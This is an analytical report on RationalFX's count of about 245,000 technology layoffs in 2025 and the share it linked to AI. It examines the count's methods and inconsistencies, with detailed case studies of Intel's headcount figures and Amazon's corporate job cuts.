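# The RationalFX count of 245,000 technology layoffs in 2025 and the share it attributed to AI

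## What RationalFX reported and how it counted

In January 2026 RationalFX, a UK-based publisher of financial information, reported that technology companies around the world had laid off 244,851 people in 2025. It assigned 170,630 of these layoffs, or 69.7%, to companies headquartered in the United States. It also linked 69,840 of the worldwide total, or 28.5%, to artificial intelligence and automation. News sites in several countries repeated the numbers within days.

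Technology companies hired heavily during the Covid-19 pandemic and have been cutting staff since 2022. By RationalFX's count, they cut about 281,000 jobs in 2024, so the 2025 total is roughly 13% lower. No government keeps a worldwide count of technology layoffs, so the figures in the press come from private trackers, which tally layoffs from company announcements, news reports and legal filings. Their totals can differ widely. Layoffs.fyi, one of RationalFX's own sources, had recorded 122,549 layoffs by 19 December 2025, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Tech Company Layoffs Of 2025* (2025), about half of what RationalFX reported for the year.

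A layoff is a dismissal that an employer decides on for business reasons rather than the worker's conduct. A company's headcount is the number of people it employs on a given date. Headcount can fall without layoffs through attrition, when people resign or retire and the company does not replace them. An announced cut is a reduction that an employer says it will make. It may take years and may end up larger or smaller than announced. The U.S. Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give advance notice of a mass layoff or plant closing. WARN notices are public, but they cover only workplaces in the United States.

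An AI-attributed cut is one that the company, the press or a tracker links to AI, whether or not AI caused it. The link to AI can take three forms:

- **Replacement by AI:** software now does the work, as when a company closes a help desk because a chatbot answers its customers.
- **Cut to fund AI:** a company dismisses people to free money for data centres, chips or AI researchers. Software need not take over any of their tasks.
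- **Cut after AI disruption:** AI has changed a company's market or taken its customers, as when students drop a paid homework service because they can ask a chatbot.

A single count of "AI layoffs" may combine all of these, but only replacement by AI means that a machine now does someone's former job.

### The publisher and its releases

Journalists have described RationalFX variously as a financial services firm, a research firm and, in Business Today's *2 lakh fired, and counting* (2025), a "personal finance and trading education platform". The name was earlier the brand of Rational Foreign Exchange Limited, a London company that exchanged currency and made payments for businesses and individuals. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's notice *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited enters special administration* reports that the company entered special administration, an insolvency procedure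 for payment firms, on 29 November 2023. City AM's *Funds not protected as Canary Wharf firm RationalFX goes under* covered the failure under the brand name. Mellor's judgment *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited (in Special Administration), Re* (2025) records that in July 2025 the administrators were still asking the High Court to approve a plan for returning customers' money.

By then layoff reports were appearing under the RationalFX name. It is unclear who now publishes under that name, or what connection the publisher has with the failed company. *The Tech Industry's Workforce Crisis* (Cohen, 2025) linked to the original of one 2025 report, which was in a part of the RationalFX website about forex brokers, the firms through which people trade currencies. Alan Cohen is the analyst RationalFX quotes in most of its releases.

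RationalFX published the full-year numbers in two releases. The first came out in early January 2026, and Mzekandaba (2026) covered it for a South African technology site on 9 January in *2025 global tech sector layoffs surpass 200k*. ITEdgeNews (2026) later reprinted the release. The second, signed by Daniel Lane, came out near the end of the month and ranked companies by AI-related layoffs. African Eye Report's *2025's AI-related Tech Job Cuts Neared 70,000* (2026) contains a copy.

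In both, RationalFX invited readers to reuse its data and graphics in return for attribution and a link. Links from other sites tend to raise a website's position in search results, so a widely copied layoff count has promotional value for a financial website. That may help explain why RationalFX issued new totals so often in the autumn, usually tied to whichever company was then in the news, but it is no reason to reject the numbers.

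### How the count works

The fullest account of the method is in a summer 2025 report, with data up to 27 July, that survives as Electronics Media's *The Tech Industry's Workforce Crisis* (2025). RationalFX's analysts started with the layoffs recorded since the beginning of the year by TrueUp, a technology job portal. They then searched other sources, including the news site TechCrunch, Layoffs.fyi and several WARN databases. They added up the layoffs at each company, classified companies by the country of their headquarters, and ranked both companies and countries by total layoffs.

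In January 2026 RationalFX named the same four sources and referred readers to its full report for the complete method. Nothing in the January releases suggests that it had changed its procedure.

In the summer text, RationalFX did not explain how it avoided counting the same layoff more than once, although one layoff can appear in a news story, on two trackers and in a WARN notice. It also did not define a technology company. Its lists include the battery maker Northvolt, the rocket company Blue Origin, the furniture retailer Wayfair and the telephone companies Verizon and Telefónica. A tracker with a narrower definition of the sector would leave some of these out and report a smaller total from the same news.

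The company entries also measure different things. RationalFX calculated Intel's 33,900, the largest entry, by subtracting a planned headcount from an earlier one. The computer maker HP planned to cut between 4,000 and 6,000 jobs, and RationalFX entered 6,000, according to its late November release, published in African Eye Report as *HP's New 6,000 Job Cuts Push Tech Sector Layoffs to 241,818* (2025). HP expected the restructuring to deliver its full savings by fiscal 2028. The 5,000 entered for the chip maker STMicroelectronics covered three years and included about 2,000 people whom the company expected to leave anyway. The 12,000 for Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company, came from a plan running to April 2026.

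RationalFX wrote that 244,851 employees "have been laid off", but that wording is too strong because the total includes plans, upper estimates and expected departures. Some of the people counted still had their jobs at the end of 2025, and some of them may keep those jobs.

Other features of the method push the count down. RationalFX left voluntary buyouts, in which a company pays people to resign, out of its May data, as it noted in the release behind ITEdgeNews' *Google's suspected layoffs could push tech sector job cuts to 250K* (2025). In November it left out a round of layoffs in Apple's sales team because Apple had given no number. RationalFX called its total a minimum for such reasons. But the total uses the top of HP's range, so it is not strictly a minimum, and the published material does not show whether the omissions outweigh the overstatements.

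### Countries, states and the headquarters rule

RationalFX assigns all of a company's layoffs to the country of its head office, wherever the employees worked, so one large company can account for nearly all of a smaller country's total. The table compares each country's January total with its largest company entry in RationalFX's 2025 lists.

| Country | Layoffs assigned | Largest company entry | Share of country total |
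|---|---:|---|---:|
| United States | 170,630 | Intel, 33,900 | 20% |
| India | 19,049 | TCS, 12,000 | 63% |
| Japan | 11,608 | Panasonic, 10,000 | 86% |
| Ireland | 11,500 | Accenture, 11,000 | 96% |
| Spain | 7,450 | Telefónica, 7,000 | 94% |
| Switzerland | 5,156 | STMicroelectronics, 5,000 | 97% |
| Sweden | 3,718 | Northvolt, about 3,000 | about 80% |

Israel (3,446), Canada (3,039) and the United Kingdom (1,866) complete the ten countries that RationalFX listed.

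Ireland is the clearest case. Accenture, a consulting company with its head office in Dublin, accounts for 11,000 of the layoffs counted there, which leaves only 500 for every other company in the country. InsiderPH's *Accenture job cuts hit 22,000 in 2025* (2025) reported from the company's data that its worldwide headcount fell from 790,692 in May 2025 to 779,273 in August, a drop that closely matches the 11,000. The Irish total therefore mostly reflects Accenture's offices around the world.

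Other companies' layoffs also can't all be assigned to the country of their head office. Panasonic planned to make roughly half of its 10,000 cuts outside Japan. Unions expected a little over 5,000 of Telefónica's 7,000 cuts to be in Spain. STMicroelectronics has its head office near Geneva, but in 2024 it employed 11,500 people in France and 12,700 in Italy, and the French and Italian governments were pressing it to limit the layoffs.

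For the United States, the rule adds foreign jobs to the total. Early in 2025 Amazon closed its Quebec warehouses and laid off about 1,900 people. RationalFX's September release, *More than 166,000 tech jobs lost so far in 2025* (ITEdgeNews, 2025), describes the closure under Amazon's entry. These workers belong to the American total because Amazon's head office is in Seattle. Counting them under Canada would have raised that country's total from 3,039 to about 4,900.

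In July RationalFX pointed out that American companies were also cutting jobs in their offices and factories abroad. Its early January release did not repeat this point. It called the United States the country with the most layoffs and wrote of 170,630 people "working in 220 companies", which a reader could easily take to mean 170,630 people in the United States. An article in Network World, an American trade publication, explained that the number covered "both domestic and offshore operations", as quoted in Slashdot's *Global Tech-Sector Layoffs Surpass 244,000 In 2025* (2026). But the Network World article also listed Accenture among the major US companies, although RationalFX had counted it under Ireland.

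The state totals also follow the headquarters rule. RationalFX assigned 73,499 layoffs to California, or 43% of the American total, and Intel's entry makes up 46% of them. It assigned 42,221 to Washington State, where Amazon (19,555) and Microsoft (19,215) account for 92% of the total. Verizon and IBM have their head offices in New York, so under the same rule their entries of 15,000 and 9,000 would add 24,000 layoffs to that state's total, wherever the employees worked. These totals therefore don't measure how many people in each state lost their jobs. A state's WARN notices would be a better source, since they record layoffs by workplace.

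### The running total

RationalFX updated its count through the year. The October rows below come from two 2025 ITEdgeNews articles, *Accenture slashes 11,000 jobs as global tech layoffs hit 180,000 in 2025* and *Broadcom announces new layoffs amid 185,000 tech job cuts in 2025*, and from Business Today for the rounded numbers at the end of the month. A dash means that RationalFX's release for that date included no AI count.

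| Date in 2025 | All layoffs | AI-attributed | AI share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 May | 90,471 | – | – |
| 27 July | 138,978 | – | – |
| September | 166,387 | 37,702 | 22.7% |
| 1 October | 180,094 | 50,184 | 27.9% |
| 21 October | 184,569 | 50,309 | 27.3% |
| 30 October | about 202,000 | about 64,000 | about 32% |
| 26 November | 241,818 | – | – |
| 31 December | 244,851 | 69,840 | 28.5% |

The total grew unevenly, mainly because of the timing of a few very large announcements. It rose by almost 40,000 in the four weeks to 26 November, when Verizon's 15,000, Telefónica's 7,000 and HP's 6,000 entered the list, and by only 3,033 in the next five weeks. RationalFX had been using a daily average to forecast the year's total. In May it calculated 646 layoffs a day and forecast 235,871 by December, and in July it raised the forecast to 242,713. Both forecasts were close to the final number,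 but the daily average is misleading because the count did not rise steadily.

This is even more true of the AI count. Between the September release and 1 October it rose by 12,482, and Accenture's 11,000 was new to the list. In the last days of October it rose by about 14,000, the size of the corporate cut Amazon had just announced. HP's 6,000 followed in November. Amazon and HP total 20,000, slightly more than the rise of 19,656 between 1 October and the end of the year. RationalFX must therefore have lowered or removed some earlier entry, though it did not mention doing so.

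The AI share fell back from 32% to 28.5% because RationalFX did not label most of the large November cuts as AI-related. Its decision on one company could change the share substantially, because Amazon's 14,000 cuts make up a fifth of the final AI count.

The RationalFX releases also contain smaller inconsistencies. The early January release put Microsoft at 19,215 in one paragraph and 20,009 in the next. Microsoft ranks second after Intel only with the higher number, because Amazon is at 19,555. The combined total that RationalFX gave for Intel, Amazon and Microsoft, about 72,700, fits only the lower number, but Mzekandaba repeated the higher one alongside the same total. RationalFX also gave Europe's share as 13.5%, which was right in November, but the January numbers, 32,608 out of 244,851, make it 13.3%. The September release has a stated cut-off of 14 August but includes layoffs from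 September.

These slips barely affect a total of this size, but they suggest that RationalFX carried text over from one release to the next without checking it against the new data. Anyone quoting a company's entry should therefore look at more than one release.

### The AI list

In late January RationalFX named the ten companies with the most AI-related layoffs. The right-hand column adds each company's total 2025 layoffs, where RationalFX's other releases give a figure.

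| Company | AI-related layoffs | All layoffs in RationalFX's lists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 14,000 | 19,555 |
| TCS | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Accenture | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| IBM | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| HP | 6,000 | 8,100 |
| Salesforce | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Duolingo | 2,000 | – |
| Workday | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| OpenText | 1,600 | – |
| Autodesk | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| **Total** | **62,700** | |

The ten entries make up 90% of the 69,840 layoffs attributed to AI. Amazon, TCS and Accenture account for 37,000, more than half. An error in any of the larger entries would therefore change the AI count noticeably.

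RationalFX attributed only part of the year's cuts at Amazon, HP and Salesforce to AI, apparently those from one announcement at each company. It attributed every job cut at TCS, Accenture and IBM to AI, regardless of department or country.

RationalFX has not published a rule for calling a cut AI-related. Its summer method text describes how the analysts collected, added and sorted layoffs, but neither it nor the January releases include a step for identifying causes. RationalFX also changed its description of the 69,840 cuts during January. Early in the month, it described them as "directly linked to the adoption of AI and automation technologies". By late January, it was attributing them to "company restructuring and the expanding use of AI", which could describe almost any large reorganisation at a technology company in 2025.

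RationalFX wrote in its September release that many companies were replacing employees with AI but that few would publicly admit it. This makes it harder to work out what the AI label was based on. The analysts did not say whether the AI count omits those companies or relies on something besides company statements.

RationalFX also seems to have applied the AI label inconsistently. In October it described Microsoft's layoffs as part of a "strategic pivot towards artificial intelligence and cloud services", but Microsoft is absent from its AI list, where either version of the company's entry would have put it first. Amazon announced a further 16,000 corporate cuts in late January 2026, but it is missing from RationalFX's ranking of AI-related layoffs for the new year, which appears in BusinessGhana's *AI blamed for one in five tech layoffs* (2026). The payments company Block came first in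 that ranking with 4,000. RationalFX may have had a good reason to treat Amazon's October and January cuts differently, but without a published rule nobody outside the firm can check it.

Without such a rule, readers also cannot divide the 69,840 into replacement by AI, cuts to fund AI and cuts after AI disruption. Some readers have treated them all as replacement. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) attributed about 27.3% of layoffs to "AI replacing workers" in its headline. That percentage combines RationalFX's AI count of 1 October with its total from three weeks later, but the mismatch hardly changes the result. The change in meaning matters more, because RationalFX had described those cuts only as "directly related" to companies' introduction of AI and automation tools.

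RationalFX claimed more than its data showed. In the early January release, Cohen called the rapid adoption of automation and AI "the dominant force behind last year's job cuts". His firm had linked 28.5% of the cuts to AI and automation, which leaves about 175,000 layoffs with no such link. AI could still have been the largest single cause, but RationalFX published no breakdown of the remaining 71.5% that would show this. Cohen may also have believed that companies were hiding AI's part in their decisions, but he didn't estimate how many were.

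He had taken a different view a few months earlier. In late October, with the AI share near its highest point, Cohen told reporters it was "unlikely" that AI was replacing people on a massive scale, and said companies were restructuring by cutting roles that software could handle more efficiently. In November he put the excesses of the previous growth cycle first among the causes and called AI "another increasingly important factor". In early January he contrasted the 2025 layoffs with earlier waves "driven by over-hiring". Later that month RationalFX again named the unwinding of pandemic-era over-hiring as a reason for the 2025 layoffs, alongside AI.

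## Intel: the largest entry, found by subtraction

The chip maker Intel accounts for 33,900 of the 244,851 layoffs in RationalFX's total, or about 14%. RationalFX calculated this number by subtracting the 75,000 employees Intel was aiming to have at the end of 2025 from the 108,900 it had at the end of 2024. It published the result in July 2025 and repeated it in January 2026. Intel's later filings show that its headcount fell by 23,800, and layoffs probably account for no more than about 14,500 of that.

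### How RationalFX reached 33,900

RationalFX's first figure for Intel was lower. Its June report, *The Tech Industry's Workforce Crisis* (Cohen, 2025), put Intel's job cuts at 21,780, exactly 20% of 108,900. That percentage matched April news reports that Intel would cut about a fifth of its staff. Dynamic Business (2025) gave RationalFX's estimate as 20,000 to 25,000.

Intel announced its headcount target of 75,000 on 24 July, and within days RationalFX switched to calculating Intel's layoffs by subtraction. The change in method added 12,120 layoffs to the worldwide count, a quarter of the count's growth between 20 May and 27 July.

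RationalFX knew that its number was higher than the one in the press and defended it. *Research finds global tech sector layoffs close to 140,000* (Lane, 2025) quoted Alan Cohen, who acknowledged media reports of 25,000 job cuts but pointed to the 108,900 employees in Intel's annual filing. He argued that if Intel wanted a workforce of 75,000 by the end of the year, "the number of layoffs there will reach 33,900".

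Cohen's arithmetic is correct and he was open about both inputs, but they cover different groups of people. In its second-quarter results, Intel (2025) gave its target as "a core workforce of about 75,000 employees". The core workforce excludes Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Intel's other subsidiaries. The 108,900 figure included those subsidiaries, along with about 4,000 people in a memory-chip business that Intel was selling. Intel also expected to reach the target through layoffs and attrition, so even subtracting figures for the same group would not have given the number of layoffs.

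Intel's wording made the first mistake easy to make. In a memo to staff that Intel published the same day, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan wrote of "a global workforce of about 75,000 employees", without the word "core". RationalFX cited Reuters for the target, and the Reuters report in The Standard's *Intel is cutting more jobs* also referred to headcount without specifying "core". But both the memo and the report mentioned attrition.

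Some journalists made the same subtraction. Entrepreneur's *Intel Is Laying Off 33,000 Employees in Turnaround Plan* described the cuts as additional to some 21,000 that Intel had supposedly made from April to June, when its core headcount fell by only 1,200. Others used core headcount for both figures. CRN's *Intel's Earnings Bombshell* subtracted 75,000 from the 99,500 core employees at the end of 2024 and got 24,500, and Fortune (2025) used the same two numbers. The 25,000 that Cohen rejected was therefore much closer to Intel's plan than his own number.

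RationalFX's wording also became firmer over time. In July it wrote that 33,900 employees had lost their jobs or would lose them by the end of the year. In September it wrote, in a release carried by ITEdgeNews (2025), that Intel "is laying off roughly 33,900 employees this year". By January, in the text that ITEdgeNews (2026) reprinted, Intel had "cut 33,900 jobs last year". RationalFX could have checked the number before then, because Intel reported in the autumn that it had 88,400 employees at the end of September. Intel would have had to lose another 13,400 in three months to reach 75,000 across the whole company.

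### Intel's headcount at the end of 2025

Intel (2026) published its year-end headcount on 22 January, about two weeks after RationalFX's first January release. Intel's annual report (*Form 10-K*) gives the same total. The table combines these numbers with those from the July results.

| Employees | Dec 2024 | June 2025 | Sept 2025 | Dec 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Core Intel | 99,500 | 96,400 | 83,300 | 80,100 |
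| Mobileye and other subsidiaries | 5,400 | 5,000 | 5,100 | 5,000 |
| NAND memory business | 4,000 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **108,900** | **101,400** | **88,400** | **85,100** |

The total fell by 23,800, which is 10,100 less than RationalFX's entry. Intel also missed its target of 75,000 for its core workforce, ending the year 5,100 above it.

About 7,000 of the 23,800 employees left Intel's count because Intel sold the businesses they worked in. It completed the sale of its NAND flash memory business to the Korean company SK Hynix in March 2025. In September it sold 51% of Altera, a maker of programmable chips, and stopped counting Altera's roughly 3,000 employees. A change of owner is not a layoff, and any later layoffs by a new owner would belong under that owner's name.

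Excluding the two sales and a small decline at the subsidiaries, core headcount fell by about 16,400. The next table shows how much the result depends on which numbers one chooses.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---:|
| All staff in Dec 2024 minus the core target (RationalFX) | 33,900 |
| Core staff in Dec 2024 minus the core target | 24,500 |
| All staff in Dec 2024 minus all staff in Dec 2025 | 23,800 |
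| Core staff in Dec 2024 minus core staff in Dec 2025 | 19,400 |
| The same, without Altera | 16,400 |

### From headcount to layoffs

Even 16,400 is not a count of layoffs. A company's headcount changes for several reasons at once:

*fall in headcount = layoffs + resignations + retirements and buyouts + staff who leave with sold units − new hires*

Subtracting one headcount from another shows how much smaller a company became, as long as both counts cover the same units and neither is a forecast. It does not show why people left, and it can overstate or understate layoffs. For example, if a company dismisses 5,000 people and hires 5,000 others, its headcount stays the same and subtraction shows no layoffs.

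Intel's annual report allows a rough estimate of how many employees resigned and how many left for other reasons. Intel's "undesired turnover" was 7.9% in 2025, up from 5.9% in 2024. This rate covers regular employees who left voluntarily and excludes retirements, buyouts, eliminated jobs and sold businesses. Intel does not say which headcount it divides by, but 7.9% of an average core workforce of about 90,000 would be some 7,000 resignations. That leaves about 9,400 of the 16,400 for layoffs, retirements and buyouts. The true number is higher, because each new employee offsets one departure. Intel reported that it "limited hiring" but did not say how many people it hired.

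Intel also wrote in its annual report that the 2025 restructuring plan reduced its core workforce by approximately 15% from the June level, which would be about 14,500 people. The two estimates are compatible if Intel hired around 5,000 people during the year. But the 15% may include some attrition, because core headcount without Altera fell by about 14% from all causes between June and December, so 14,500 is probably near the top of the plausible range. Layoffs in the first half of the year could add to it, though not by much, since core headcount fell by only 3,100 in those six months.

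Severance costs also suggest a number well below 33,900. By the end of 2025 Intel had recorded $1.45 billion in severance charges under the plan. That comes to about $100,000 each for 14,500 people, but only $43,000 each for 33,900. In 2024 Intel recorded $2.3 billion for a round of roughly 15,000 cuts, or about $150,000 each. The 2024 round included buyouts and early retirement packages, so the comparison is loose.

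### Press figures and WARN notices

Most press figures for Intel fell between 20,000 and 25,000. *Intel plans to slash 25,000 jobs in 2025* (Lutz, 2025) gave the highest. GuruFocus' *Intel, Microsoft Lead Tech Layoffs Slowdown* (2025) reported about 22,000 from Layoffs.fyi data, a figure based on the April plan to cut 20% of staff. CRN put Intel first in its year-end list with 21,000. Tom's Hardware subtracted the September headcount from the 108,900 and wrote that Intel had "fired 20,500 people", although it had just noted that the 108,900 included Altera's staff.

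These numbers are close to the actual 23,800 drop in Intel's headcount, but partly by coincidence. Some came from an early report of a plan and others from subtraction, and all are well above the likely number of layoffs.

WARN notices list only layoffs, so their totals exclude attrition. The table adds up the 2025 notices in WARNTracker's *95 WARN Layoff Notices for Intel from May 2001 to Dec 2025* and compares them with a second database, Layoff Tracker. The second California number is Layoff Tracker's total minus the numbers for the other four states.

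| State | WARNTracker | Layoff Tracker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oregon | 2,943 | 3,178 |
| California | 1,763 | 1,477 |
| Arizona | 793 | 793 |
| New Mexico | 227 | 227 |
| Texas | 110 | 110 |
| **Total** | **5,836** | **5,785** |

The higher Oregon number agrees with local reporting. Buckley (2025) wrote that Intel had cut around 2,500 jobs there over the summer, and that the company told the state in November it would lay off another 669 people in Hillsboro and Aloha. WARNTracker lists only the Hillsboro sites, which probably explains its lower number. In California, Intel filed several notices within days of each other in July, and some may cover the same people.

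The notices therefore document roughly 5,800 layoffs, about a sixth of RationalFX's entry. This is a minimum, because WARN does not cover Intel's large operations abroad, including its factories in Ireland and Israel, and smaller layoffs in the United States may not require a notice. The notices list about twice as many layoffs in Oregon as in California, where RationalFX counts all 33,900 because it assigns layoffs to the state where a company has its headquarters.

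### What a corrected entry would change

If RationalFX had entered 14,500 for Intel, its worldwide total would have been about 225,500 instead of 244,851. Intel would also have fallen from first place to below Amazon, Microsoft and Verizon, although their entries need checking too. For Verizon, RationalFX used the reported size of the planned cut rather than the change in headcount, so the ranking compares companies by different methods.

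The correction would also raise the share of layoffs that RationalFX attributed to AI from 28.5% to about 31%. None of Intel's cuts are in the AI count, so a smaller Intel entry would reduce the total but leave the 69,840 layoffs attributed to AI unchanged.

### Why Intel is not on the AI list

In its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, Intel gave ordinary business reasons for its cuts. It said it wanted to lower expenses, simplify its organisation and remove layers of management. It also planned to spend less on low-priority projects and more on its main businesses, chips for personal computers and servers.

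Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024, $821 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.9 billion in the second. Tan lowered the target for operating expenses from $17.5 billion to $17 billion for 2025 and set it at $16 billion for 2026. The company also dropped planned factories in Germany and Poland, slowed construction in Ohio and began moving its assembly and testing work from Costa Rica to Vietnam and Malaysia.

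Management was the other main target. CTech quoted an April memo in which Tan complained that many teams were "eight or more layers deep" and that many managers cared most about the size of their teams. In July, finance chief David Zinsner told Reuters that Intel had removed about half of its management layers.

None of these statements mention software taking over employees' work. The annual report refers to AI-driven design tools as an aid to research and development, not as a reason for the layoffs. RationalFX seems to have interpreted the cuts the same way. In July Cohen said that companies were replacing skilled workers with automation and AI, but he named Intel as an example of a different cause, "profitability and financial troubles". In its October list of the largest layoffs, IEEE ComSoc also attributed Intel's cuts to costs and reorganisation after years of setbacks.

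Expensive factories and years of technical delays explain Intel's cuts better than AI disruption does. Revenue in Intel's data-centre and AI division rose by 5% in 2025. The largest losses were in its manufacturing business, which had an operating loss of $10.3 billion, while the divisions that sell Intel's own chips made an operating profit of $12.7 billion. Some of the cuts could arguably still be classed as following AI disruption. The AI boom shifted spending towards the graphics processors that Nvidia sells, a market in which Intel has struggled to compete, and this may have made Intel's recovery harder.

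Leaving Intel off the AI list was therefore reasonable. However, a generous reading of RationalFX's late January description of the AI count could include Intel, and adding its 33,900 layoffs would have raised the AI share from 28.5% to 42%.

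## Amazon: the largest cut attributed to AI

The largest entry on RationalFX's AI list is the 14,000 corporate job cuts that Amazon announced on 28 October 2025. In its early January release, carried in ITEdgeNews' *2025's tech layoffs total 245,000* (2026), RationalFX wrote that Amazon had named AI in its memo to staff as "the reason behind its latest workforce reduction". This overstates what Amazon wrote. Beth Galetti, the human resources chief who signed the memo, mentioned AI once, as a reason for Amazon to become leaner, and wrote mainly about bureaucracy and layers of management. Two days later, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that AI had not really driven the cut.

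### What Amazon's executives said in 2025

Jassy had raised the subject in an email to staff on 17 June. He wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of work, according to ITPro's *Andy Jassy memo warns staff that Amazon will "need fewer people"*. He said the net effect was hard to know, but he expected efficiency gains from AI to shrink the corporate workforce "in the next few years". He repeated the message in a CNBC interview that Fortune (2025) covered on 1 July, adding that AI was already freeing employees from rote work. He did not give a number with either forecast.

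The first report of actual cuts came on 14 October, when Del Rey (2025) wrote in *Amazon is planning a new wave of layoffs, sources say* that Amazon was preparing to cut up to 15% of its human resources staff and probably jobs in other divisions. Del Rey's sources did not know the total number of cuts.

Amazon published Galetti's memo on its website two weeks later. She began by citing a note Jassy had written the year before about running Amazon like "the world's largest startup", and said the new cuts continued that work. She wrote that Amazon would get stronger by "further reducing bureaucracy, removing layers, and shifting resources" towards its "biggest bets". It would cut in some areas and hire in others, reducing corporate roles by about 14,000 overall.

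Galetti mentioned AI only once, near the end. She expected employees to ask why Amazon was cutting jobs while it was doing well, and answered that the world was changing quickly. She called the current generation of AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and wrote that it was helping companies innovate much faster. She concluded that Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly, with fewer layers and more ownership". She mentioned layers four times in all, and did not write that AI had taken over any of the work.

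Another passage may refer to AI indirectly. Galetti wrote that in 2026 Amazon would keep hiring in key areas while looking for more places to "realize efficiency gains", "as Andy talked about earlier this year". Jassy had used "efficiency gains" in June to describe the effect of AI. But this passage is about 2026, not the 14,000 cuts.

On the earnings call of 30 October, Jassy said more directly that the announcement was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". His explanation was "It's culture." Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) has the same wording.

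Jassy's remarks after he mentioned "culture" point to the company's structure. He said that a company growing as fast as Amazon had ends up with "a lot more people" and "a lot more layers", as quoted in CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*. This explanation matches the main part of Galetti's memo. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, instead took "culture" to mean that the employees were a poor cultural fit.

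### The 16,000 cuts of January 2026

On 28 January 2026 Amazon announced about 16,000 more corporate cuts. In her second memo (Amazon, 2026), Galetti gave much the same reasons as before: "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". She said that many teams had finished reorganising in October and that the others had only now done so. She did not mention AI, although she wrote of "a world that's changing faster than ever".

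The two rounds look like parts of one plan. On 27 October, the day before the first memo, Reuters reported that Amazon was aiming to cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs (cited in Smolyn, *Amazon lays off thousands amid boosts in AI investments*). The two announcements total exactly 30,000, and the German broadcaster DW described the January round as completing the October one.

Together, the cuts equal almost 9% of Amazon's corporate workforce of about 350,000. GeekWire's *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts* (2026) dates that workforce figure to early 2023. Amazon employs about 1.56 million people in all, most of them in warehouses and delivery.

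Galetti wrote that announcing broad cuts every few months was "not our plan", but that each team would continue to make adjustments. She said Amazon would also keep hiring in areas it considered strategic, but not how many people it would hire, so the January memo does not show how far the corporate headcount would fall.

The day before the second memo, Amazon announced it was closing its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh grocery stores. Its WARN notices in California soon listed 4,865 layoffs at ten locations, most of them at Fresh stores, according to the Miami Herald. These store jobs are separate from the 16,000 corporate cuts, so anyone checking that figure against WARN notices would have to exclude them.

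RationalFX added the 16,000 layoffs to its 2026 count. By mid-February they made up more than half of the roughly 30,000 technology layoffs it had recorded for the year, according to LeadDev's *Amazon alone is responsible for 52% of tech layoffs in 2026* (2026).

### Replacement, funding or disruption

There is little evidence that AI replaced the people Amazon dismissed. Galetti did not claim that it had, and Jassy's June forecast concerned the next few years. Some support comes from an anonymous employee at Amazon's European headquarters in Luxembourg, interviewed in a Bloomberg article that Transport Topics reprinted as *Amazon to Lay Off 370 at European HQ Amid Global Cuts*. The employee expected software developers to bear much of the cut because technology companies were handing coding work to AI, but also blamed Amazon's hiring binge during the pandemic.

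Neither memo breaks down the layoffs by occupation. A breakdown would help because managers should make up an unusually large share of the people dismissed if Amazon was mainly removing layers of management, and developers should if AI was taking over coding. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reports that Amazon booked the severance costs mainly under technology and infrastructure, sales and marketing, and general administration, but these categories are too broad to show which explanation is right.

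The evidence that Amazon cut jobs to fund AI is better. Galetti wrote of shifting resources to the company's biggest bets, and AI was plainly one of them. In May, Jassy told analysts that a company with Amazon's view of AI was "going to invest very aggressively" in it, according to Fortune (2025). Smolyn put Amazon's expected capital spending for 2025 at more than $120 billion, nearly 50% more than the year before. LeadDev reported that the company planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, compared with its operating income of $80 billion in 2025. Spending on this scale gave Amazon good reason to save money elsewhere.

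The savings from the October cut would have been small by comparison. Assuming each job cost Amazon $300,000 a year, cutting 14,000 of them would save $4.2 billion a year, or about 3.5% of $120 billion. That could pay for many AI researchers but not for much of a data-centre programme. Jassy also denied a financial motive. His denial is hard to accept entirely, since dismissing 14,000 people saves money whatever the reason, but neither he nor Galetti said the savings would go to AI.

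Galetti's argument about speed is closest to the category of disruption by AI. She believed that AI was making companies faster, so Amazon had to become faster too. On that view, AI had changed the competition before Amazon lost any customers to it. Amazon is an unusual example of a disrupted company, because its sales rose by 12% in the third quarter of 2025 and revenue at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, rose by 20%.

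### Whether the AI label fits

Several things support RationalFX's attribution of the cuts to AI. Galetti brought up AI when she explained why a successful company was cutting jobs. Four months before the corporate job cuts, the chief executive, Jassy, had told staff that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. His denial was also hedged, with "not really" and "not right now at least". He had reason to be careful, because the announcement had set off fears of mass job losses to AI.

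Journalists read the memo the same way RationalFX did. The trade publication CRN ran the headline *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’*. In late January, RationalFX described its AI count as covering company restructuring along with the expanding use of AI, which is broad enough to include Amazon. In the same release, published in African Eye Report, analyst Alan Cohen described the year's AI-related cuts as a "deliberate reallocation of investment from labour toward AI infrastructure". His claim is about funding, and it fits Amazon better than a claim that AI had replaced workers would.

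However, Amazon's effort to remove layers began before Jassy's June 2025 email forecasting the effects of AI. The trade publication Retail Dive linked the cuts to his September 2024 note, which said that Amazon would review how it was organised. Journalists also reported causes unrelated to AI. According to GeekWire, Bloomberg wrote that Jassy still found parts of the company "unwieldy" after the 27,000 job cuts of 2022 and 2023. Reuters' sources said that the October cut was so large partly because too few people had resigned when Amazon ordered staff back to the office five days a week.

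Another problem is that RationalFX left the January cuts out of its 2026 ranking of AI-related layoffs. The second round completed the reorganisation the first began, and Galetti gave the same main reasons for both. If AI caused the first 14,000 cuts, it is hard to see why it would have played no part in the next 16,000. The simplest explanation for the omission is that Galetti mentioned AI in October but not in January. A label that depends on one paragraph in a memo reflects Amazon's presentation of the decision more than its reasons for making it.

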